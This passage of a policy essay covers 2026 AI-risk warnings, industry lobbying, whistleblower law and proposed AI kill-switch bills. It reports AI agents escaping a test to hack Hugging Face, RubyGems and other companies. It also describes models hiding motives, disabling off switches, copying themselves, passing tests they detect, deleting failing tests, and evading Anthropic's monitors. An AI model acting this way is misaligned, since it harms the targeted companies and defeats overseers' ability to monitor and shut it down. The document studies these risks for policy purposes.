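Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is the easiest to check, at least in part. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, including when the question covered only the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

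AI Impacts had asked the same question in its 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the median was also 5%. Another version of the question, about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, had a median of 10%. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different respondents answered the two versions, which may explain some of the gap, but many of them probably had no firm number in mind.

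Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the typical survey respondent was, although Nolan described the survey's 10% as close to Hubinger's figure. Hubinger was referring to the death of everyone within ten years, whereas the survey question had no deadline and also counted futures in which people survive without power.

The surveys therefore support a weak version of Coxon's claim, since the typical respondent thought extinction or something comparably bad was a real possibility. They do not support the 2030 date, because the typical respondent in 2023 thought machines would not have an even chance of outperforming people at every task until 2047.

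The researchers answered the survey before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies, so they may have become more worried since then. Coxon was also writing only about the people who build the most advanced models, and most respondents did not work for the companies that build them. Marks's remark about senior employees is evidence about this group, but it is one insider's impression. The July letter is even weaker evidence because it did not mention extinction. Huamani chose the most defensible wording, reporting for the Associated Press that "some" people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

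### How Anthropic and OpenAI answered

Neither company responded immediately. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Two OpenAI safety researchers wrote in a personal capacity that they also thought the labs should slow down.

Amodei's response went further than his company's. On September 12 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opened with two of the same concerns, recursive self-improvement and the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

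In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Anthropic would still set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. This identifies the real disagreement, since Coxon objected to private companies making such decisions at all, and inviting observers leaves the decision with the company. The criticism is less fair to Amodei's wider position. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that he had also called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models before release, which would take part of the decision away from him.

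### What the companies' leaders proposed

Demis Hassabis had offered a more specific plan in a July essay, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. A partnership between government and industry would test frontier models under a board of technical experts, with enough money to attract the best people. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

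Such a body could give companies clearer rules than the improvised restrictions Washington placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But its tests would control only the release of models. An internal research model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and automated research would also take place inside companies. Pachocki's mandatory safety requirements would apply to continued development, so they could cover internal models.

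Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later called for standards that keep people in control of AI. Such standards would complement Hassabis's plan by specifying what a testing body should test for. A standard for human control might require that staff can stop a model at any time and that the model doesn't try to evade monitoring. But a model that can detect tests could pass them and then behave differently, so testers would also need to monitor it in ordinary use.

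All these proposals depend on outsiders being able to check what the companies are doing. OpenAI's record on such checks is mixed. Axios reported that New York assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

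The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

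Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company that works with outside evaluators has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that would help an attacker. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, staff who brief evaluators now have reason to share less when unsure, and evaluators most need to hear about the doubtful cases.

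The dispute also differs from the September warnings because OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, whereas Hubinger and Marks had expressed opinions and Coxon had disclosed no secrets. A company can tolerate alarming opinions from its staff and still control the evidence outsiders would need to check them.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Most private employers in the United States can fire staff for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. The main exception written for AI, California's SB 53, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable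 cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's frontier AI rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

This protection has big gaps. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not count as responsible for safety incidents, and the law does not protect posts on X. Safety researchers like the three OpenAI dismissed are more likely to qualify, but the provision does not clearly cover what they told METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

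Broader laws help in some cases. California protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a supervisor. But few laws restrict how companies develop dangerous AI, so an employee may have nothing illegal to report. Federal securities rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those rules could become more important as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to go public, because both will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, as Nolan observed. An employee who knew that a company had hidden a serious danger could then report the concealment as possible fraud on investors.

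Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no existing law. The bill will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless both chambers pass it first.

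## Objections that the warnings are self-serving or a distraction

The September warnings made some people more suspicious of AI companies than of AI. Critics accused the companies of using fear to sell their products or shut out competitors. Others argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI already causes, that nobody could test the forecasts, or that existing law could deal with dangerous AI.

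### The warnings as a business strategy

On September 23, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quoted three Republican senators who thought the companies were motivated by money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called their appeals "rent-seeking", which means using the government to make profits a company couldn't earn in open competition. He thought they wanted officials to "lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott of Florida said that businesses often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and that this meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

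Republicans were divided. President Trump called the dangers a "hoax", but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took them seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cited a count that included Cruz himself among three Republicans who had responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by calling for regulation.

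Critics on the left suspected that the warnings were advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read them as insiders' claims that their own work was "maximally important" and deserved unprecedented investment. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had suggested a slowdown in June, only days after filing confidentially to go public. But warning of extinction is a risky way to sell shares. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety".

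Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* in the American Prospect, suggested that the companies might really want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily. A company that stops training bigger models on its own saves money but may lose customers to its rivals, a risk it avoids if all of them stop together. Wimbish and Dayen described the companies' plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization". Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, added that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably unprofitable and faced competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

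The companies did need a great deal of money. *After the AI Crash* (2026) cites reports that each had annualised revenue of roughly $20 billion early in the year and that OpenAI predicted it would burn another $111 billion in cash through 2030. But much of the spending would continue during a slowdown, because the companies have already committed to buying computing power. According to *AI Is Slowing Down*, an essay sceptical of the industry's finances, Anthropic's commitments had reached about $375 billion by June, and to pay for them it needed revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029, almost nine times what it was earning in March. A slowdown might help Anthropic reach that figure if it let the company move computing power from research to customers, but it could ruin Anthropic if it made customers lose interest. The companies therefore have a financial motive to support only some kinds of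 slowdown.

The oldest commercial objection is that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, telling the New York Post that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". The Daily Wire said the companies' dream was for the government to ban open-weight models as too dangerous, which would remove their cheapest competition. But such a ban would also have a safety purpose, so a company's support for one reveals little about its motives.

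### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta, whose chief executive had mocked his rivals' talk of doom, spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These totals do not show which policies the companies lobbied for. Project On Government Oversight notes that some favour more oversight, but the Financial Times reported that the leading companies were trying to limit regulation, according to a summary by digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

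Their specific requests are more useful evidence. The law professor Zephyr Teachout lists three in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026):

- immunity from the antitrust laws against collusion
- a new federal agency to license large models
- preemption of state laws

The proposed measures could benefit large companies. Antitrust immunity would let them agree to compete less, and a licence could keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Cory Doctorow (2026) wrote that the American companies would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China, and that they might have found the story to make this possible.

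The companies' record on actual safety rules fits this theory less well. A company trying to shut out small rivals should welcome expensive audits, but OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. California's SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The resulting law still burdens the biggest companies most.

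Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 and funded candidates who favoured regulation, while people linked to OpenAI funded the other side. The industry was therefore not running a single campaign. OpenAI's record looks like ordinary resistance to regulation, whereas Anthropic's is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish for rules it could easily meet.

In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), technology policy writer Paul Barrett argued that if Dario Amodei believes the companies must slow down, he should slow down his own company, Anthropic. Barrett considered the demand for national and global rules a "misdirection play" that hid the companies' reluctance to regulate themselves. Anthropic won't pause alone because it fears losing the lead to less careful rivals, but that fear does not excuse weak precautions. Barrett also wanted stricter testing and containment, which a company can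 adopt without waiting for others.

### People who gave up money to speak

The commercial explanation is weakest for people who lost or risked money by speaking out. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although The Daily Wire pointed out that nobody knew how much OpenAI stock he still had. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In September two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, left for the non-profit METR and repeated the warnings.

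The Daily Wire suspected that Coxon's resignation was a coordinated campaign for Anthropic's benefit. Staff of three non-profits shared his post within 15 minutes, and all three, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. The three non-profits included Encode AI, which co-organised the July letter, and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Coxon denied coordinating with anyone. The grants show that the groups warning about AI are closely connected, so their statements are not fully independent. But the grants are weak evidence that Anthropic was in charge, because the AI Futures Project wants developers to pause training and publish their algorithms, which would badly hurt Anthropic.

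A desire to sell AI also can't explain why so many people outside the companies building the most advanced models worry about the risk. Most researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys did not work for those companies, but many of them took the risk seriously.

### Extinction as a distraction

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the Intercept, Lennard (2026) thought it a waste of time to guess whether tech executives were sincere. Either way, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", including those from data centres and the military use of AI. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum had begun to unite against such harms. In a Gallup poll reported in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), 70% of Americans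 opposed building AI data centres in their area.

The objection is older than the 2026 warnings. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cited the historian David C. Brock, who called such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. AI Now argues that in the policy debates of 2023, existential risk often drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing and from enforcing existing laws. Critics disagree about which danger is being neglected. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* says it is a financial crash, while others worry about mass unemployment.

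David Futrelle answered these objections from the left in the Nation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since someone who sees one should expect an infestation. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta's agents had hacked one. OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used software library. Researchers said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Futrelle concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

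His examples make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, it harms the company today and gives evidence that developers can't fully control their models. Stricter isolation and monitoring would help with both problems. This is close to Barrett's view that rules against existing dangers are the best preparation for "drastic pull-the-plug options". But containing rogue agents would do nothing about job losses, polluted water or an army that uses AI as intended, so Lennard's complaint still applies to those harms.

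In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

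This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but members of Congress have limited time. They had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October, and the think tank that counted them classed about half as "mitigating harms". But bills are easy to introduce, and the two concerns would compete when leaders decide which bills get a vote. If Congress passed a law on superintelligence and then treated AI as dealt with, Lennard would have been right about the politics even though the experiment contradicted her.

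### Forecasts that may be wrong or untestable

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, considered the executives' fears alarmist. According to Barrett, who agreed with him, Newport traced them to unusual schools of thought in Silicon Valley. He also thought that a story about technology escaping anyone's control conveniently relieved the companies of responsibility. This may explain why the beliefs spread, but it doesn't show that they are false.

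In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign group, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon had not explained how AI would kill everyone and that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He also listed failed predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars.

Jones is right that nobody has shown full recursive self-improvement, but the results Anthropic published in June are evidence of steps towards it. His list of failed forecasts is less persuasive because those forecasts promised customers and investors something they wanted.

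A bigger problem is that nobody has explained in convincing detail how a rogue AI would get from hacking to killing everyone. The Daily Wire objected that someone who predicts a catastrophe needs to "show your work", since the Hugging Face break-in was a long way from an attack on a nuclear power plant whose control systems have no internet connection. Isolated systems can still be breached. The Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, probably on USB sticks. A rogue AI might also use an engineered biological virus instead of attacking a plant. A common reply to the demand for details is that people can't predict exactly how a far more capable opponent would win. This is reasonable, and it is true of playing against a chess program, but it also makes the claim that AI could kill everyone very hard to disprove.

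Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer, agreed in *Big AI to humanity* that agents might hack their way out of containment, but called the usual stories of evil machines the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. Butterick thinks misalignment is much more likely than malice to cause a catastrophe. Most of the worried researchers would agree, because a misaligned system could do enormous harm without malice.

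The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument in 2024 that applies to all these estimates. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor thought their numbers should not guide policy. The spread of estimates supports them. Evan Hubinger's figure is over 10% within a decade, whereas David Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

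Waiting would not settle the matter either. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, that the risk of extinction over ten years is 10% and that it is zero. Surviving those ten years would lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9), and if humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to learn which view was right.

Some of the claims behind the warnings can be checked much sooner, and so can one from the sceptics:

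| Prediction | Source | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company | Ajeya Cotra | End of February 2027 |
| Anthropic will have to raise at least another $200 billion | *AI Is Slowing Down* | June 2027 |
| OpenAI will have a fully automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| An AI model will fully train its successor (over 60% likely) | Jack Clark | End of 2028 |

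Coxon's fear of extinction by the end of the decade will seem much less justified if Cotra, OpenAI and Clark all turn out to be wrong. Even if they are right, making the premise about automated research nearly certain, the premises about goals and correction will still be unresolved.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has predicted that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course. Events in the summer of 2026 provided limited, mixed evidence for this. OpenAI had time to stop its agents, but it overlooked signs of trouble for weeks.

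### Whether existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen asked why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". Teachout explains most fully how those laws would work. If people can sue a company for the harm its product causes, investors will avoid dangerous products and the company won't build them. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its serious risks, or the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale. State attorneys general and private citizens can act even when companies have captured the federal government.

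These laws would reach some of what happened in 2026, but each has a gap:

| Law | What it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | Compensation for a company that rogue agents hacked | Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone; product liability may not cover models a company never sells |
| Securities law | A company that hides serious risks from investors | Any danger the company openly discloses |
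| Consumer protection | False claims that a product is safe | A company that admits its product is dangerous |
| Computer crime law | Deliberate hacking | Break-ins by agents that nobody told to attack, since prosecutors generally have to prove intent |
| Antitrust | Agreements between rivals to raise prices or limit output | A single company that develops AI recklessly |

Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Even for smaller disasters, the gap can be large. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, for an average harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its average loss is $10 billion, and it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful.

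Investors have so far bought shares in companies that admit they might destroy civilisation, although Teachout expects that they won't. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and by September 2026 each company was worth close to $1 trillion. Investors may not have believed the warning. Even those who did had little financial reason to stay away, since they would lose no more money if humanity died out than if the company went bankrupt.

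Existing law also depends on people to enforce it. The technology writer Karl Bode argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the regulators who are supposed to protect the American public no longer function. If he is right, new federal rules would be poorly enforced too, which is a good reason to keep the state laws and private lawsuits that Teachout wants to strengthen.

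Her argument is therefore strong against replacing existing law but weak against adding to it, and she supports additional safety laws. Others oppose such laws. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

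### What a motive can show

Motive affects how much a warning reveals about what the speaker believes. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a speaker believes AI could kill everyone. An executive who would profit from the warning might be just as likely to give it without believing it, so the listener's estimate stays at 50%. An employee who would lose money by speaking might give the warning 40% of the time if she believed it and 5% of the time if she didn't. Her warning would raise the estimate to about 89%, because she is eight times as likely to give it if she believes it.

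Whether people are sincere or self-interested doesn't determine whether their warnings are correct. The critics have interests too, so rejecting claims because of motive would mean rejecting both sides' claims. Meta competes with the companies giving the warnings, and Sacks invests in technology.

Motives matter most when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Coxon's account of what executives say in private is hard to check, and so are Anthropic's figures on its own productivity. The evidence for the break-in at Hugging Face does not rest on OpenAI's word alone, because Hugging Face announced it first and outside investigators then studied the agents' messages.

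The speakers' motives are a good reason to examine their requests. Anthropic could be right about the danger even if it could profit from an antitrust exemption, and Congress could believe the warning and still refuse the exemption.

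## The kill switch bills

Two bills in Congress would require AI developers to be able to shut their models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. The House bill would let the federal government order a shutdown, while Kennedy's would leave the decision to the companies.

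### The House bill

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market rates for cloud computing. The bill imposes duties on any company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses are exempt.

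The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would update these definitions every year. The updates matter because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the cost reaches $100 million.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
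- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the model down

The bill does not define the last of these, which presumably means more than the first. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have 90 days to issue the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown, so companies might have to build the switch before they saw those standards.

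The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. Any of these would count as an incident, unless it happened during structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
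- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

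A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. OpenAI and Anthropic each took in roughly $55 million a day early in 2026, so either could have afforded the larger fine for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene, which is the more serious threat.

A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

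### Whether it fits the incidents behind it

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), cites two incidents whose problems the bill is meant to address: the break-in at Hugging Face and the June episode in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text does not clearly fit either incident.

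OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, and the bill excludes structured testing. DHS could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the test was still under way. Congress could fix this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model leaves its test environment.

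The Commerce Department used export controls to order a shutdown of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. DHS could not have used the bill to order that shutdown, because a dangerous ability is not a covered incident until the model does something with it. The bill would give DHS a separate power with better rules, but would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had complained that no coherent legal framework governed the Commerce Department's power, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

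### Kennedy's bill

Kennedy told the Senate that the bill would require anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The article does not define an "advanced" model or mention penalties or appeals, so the table compares only the main features.

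| | AI Kill Switch Act (House) | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Kennedy (Republican) |
| Systems | Those that took over $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million from them | Advanced AI models sold in the United States |
| What companies must do | Be able to stop, restrict and shut down a model; report incidents within 15 days | Have a kill switch |
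| Who can decide on a shutdown | The company or DHS | The company |
| When the government can order one | After finding that a covered incident has occurred | Never |
| First step in Congress | Introduced on July 23 | Paul blocked the fast track on September 16 |

Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The House bill's thresholds would exclude any doctor's practice, so the example is a weak objection to that bill. It is a fairer objection to a law that covers "advanced" AI without defining the term. Paul also has a point about dependence, because prescription software built on a model stops working when the developer shuts the model down.

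Kennedy's focus on sales leaves a bigger gap, because it would miss internal models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The House bill does better here. Once a company qualifies through its products, its duties seem to extend to any expensive model it runs.

### What it takes to shut a model down

A frontier model usually runs as many identical copies, each on its own group of chips. There is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it. A full shutdown takes several steps:

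1. **The developer cuts off access.** It blocks logins and the digital keys that customers' software uses to reach the model. This is quick, and the developer can limit it to one account.
2. **The developer stops the copies on its own servers.** It also has to switch off the systems that keep the service running when something breaks. Otherwise, A-Team Insight warns, they may send traffic to another region or restart the model elsewhere.
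3. **Cloud partners stop their copies.** Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres. The developer needs either direct control over those copies or a partner that will act immediately.
4. **Customers stop their agents.** An agent is ordinary software that asks the model what to do next and then does it. Without the model it can't choose another step, but a payment it has sent or a program it has started will carry on. Customers therefore also need to cancel the agent's passwords and keys.

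Some companies already sell tools for the last step. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and block the credentials an agent needs.

The House bill deals directly with the first two steps. A large cloud partner might also qualify as a covered company. But the bill leaves most of the last step to customers, since the developer only has to notify them of the government's order.

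### A model that only its developer runs

Suppose a developer runs a model only in its own data centres, and a freight company uses it in an agent that books deliveries. At 10:00 the developer's monitors show the agent breaking into a supplier's network. By 10:10 staff have suspended the freight company's account, so the agent can't choose any new actions. At 10:30 they find the same behaviour in 40 other accounts. By 11:00 they have cut off every user and stopped every copy of the model.

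The developer's switch turned the model off within an hour, but the agent had already created a login on the supplier's network and scheduled a script to copy files every night. The script works without AI, so it will run that night unless somebody finds it, and cleaning up could take days.

### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

Suppose instead that the developer had published the weights a month earlier and 50,000 people had downloaded them. The developer could still shut down its own service and remove the download page, but it would have no connection to the downloaded copies. If governments somehow found and deleted 99% of them, 500 would remain, and anyone who had one could copy it again.

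The House bill would reach few of these owners. Hobbyists are exempt, smaller companies fall below the revenue threshold, and people abroad could ignore an American order. The bill might not cover a developer that published weights without running a service. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu justified the urgency by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", the kind his bill suits best.

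TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means "a declaration rather than a control". That is too harsh on the bill as a whole but right about downloaded models. The largest ones need racks of expensive chips, so authorities could still pressure the data centres that host them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence, which would let governments cut off the hardware instead of the model. Axios notes that the chips would need protection against tampering and that countries would have to coordinate. Chips already in use would also keep running without a licence.

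A closed model would pose the same problem if someone stole its weights or it copied itself to outside machines. The House bill partly covers this. A model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would count as out of control, and DHS could then order a shutdown before a copy got out. Once copies were spread across unknown machines, the remaining options, such as shutting down parts of the internet, would do great damage and might still fail.

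### Noticing the danger in time

A kill switch only helps if someone decides to use it. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July, but it had missed signs of trouble for weeks. Lieu (2026) reports in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that the agents took tens of thousands of actions in that time. Requiring a switch would therefore not have fixed the main failure in the incident that prompted the bill.

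Anthropic's tests show how hard detection can be. According to Axios, the company tested its AI monitors on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks, caught 12 some of the time, and caught eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would save the minutes people need to respond. But an automatic switch can't react to an attack that the monitors miss, and a false alarm could cut off innocent customers.

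The government would often find out even later. The House bill gives companies 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, with no shorter deadline for emergencies. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, so a report would have been due by August 3, almost two weeks after the company told the public. An emergency power makes little sense without a much shorter deadline, and Congress could easily copy the ones in the New York and Illinois laws.

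The model itself might also interfere with a shutdown. When Lieu introduced the bill, Semafor noted that researchers had caught models trying to hide their motives, disable their off switches and copy themselves elsewhere. Developers can still shut down today's models from outside, but a much more capable model might prevent this by avoiding suspicion until it had copies elsewhere. A kill switch therefore offers the least protection in the case that worries the researchers most.

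### Wrongful and political shutdowns

The House bill would let the Trump administration decide when to use the kill switch, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* identifies as a drawback. The worry is reasonable, because an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one, and the administration has already fought with Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to blacklist the company, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

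The bill's definition of lost control makes such misuse easier. It covers any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Most big developers have probably seen something like that, so a hostile Secretary could find an incident at almost any of them. The order would have to be proportionate, and a court could strike it down, but the company might lose weeks of business first. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. If they expired after a few days unless a court approved an extension, much of the danger would be removed without delaying the first response.

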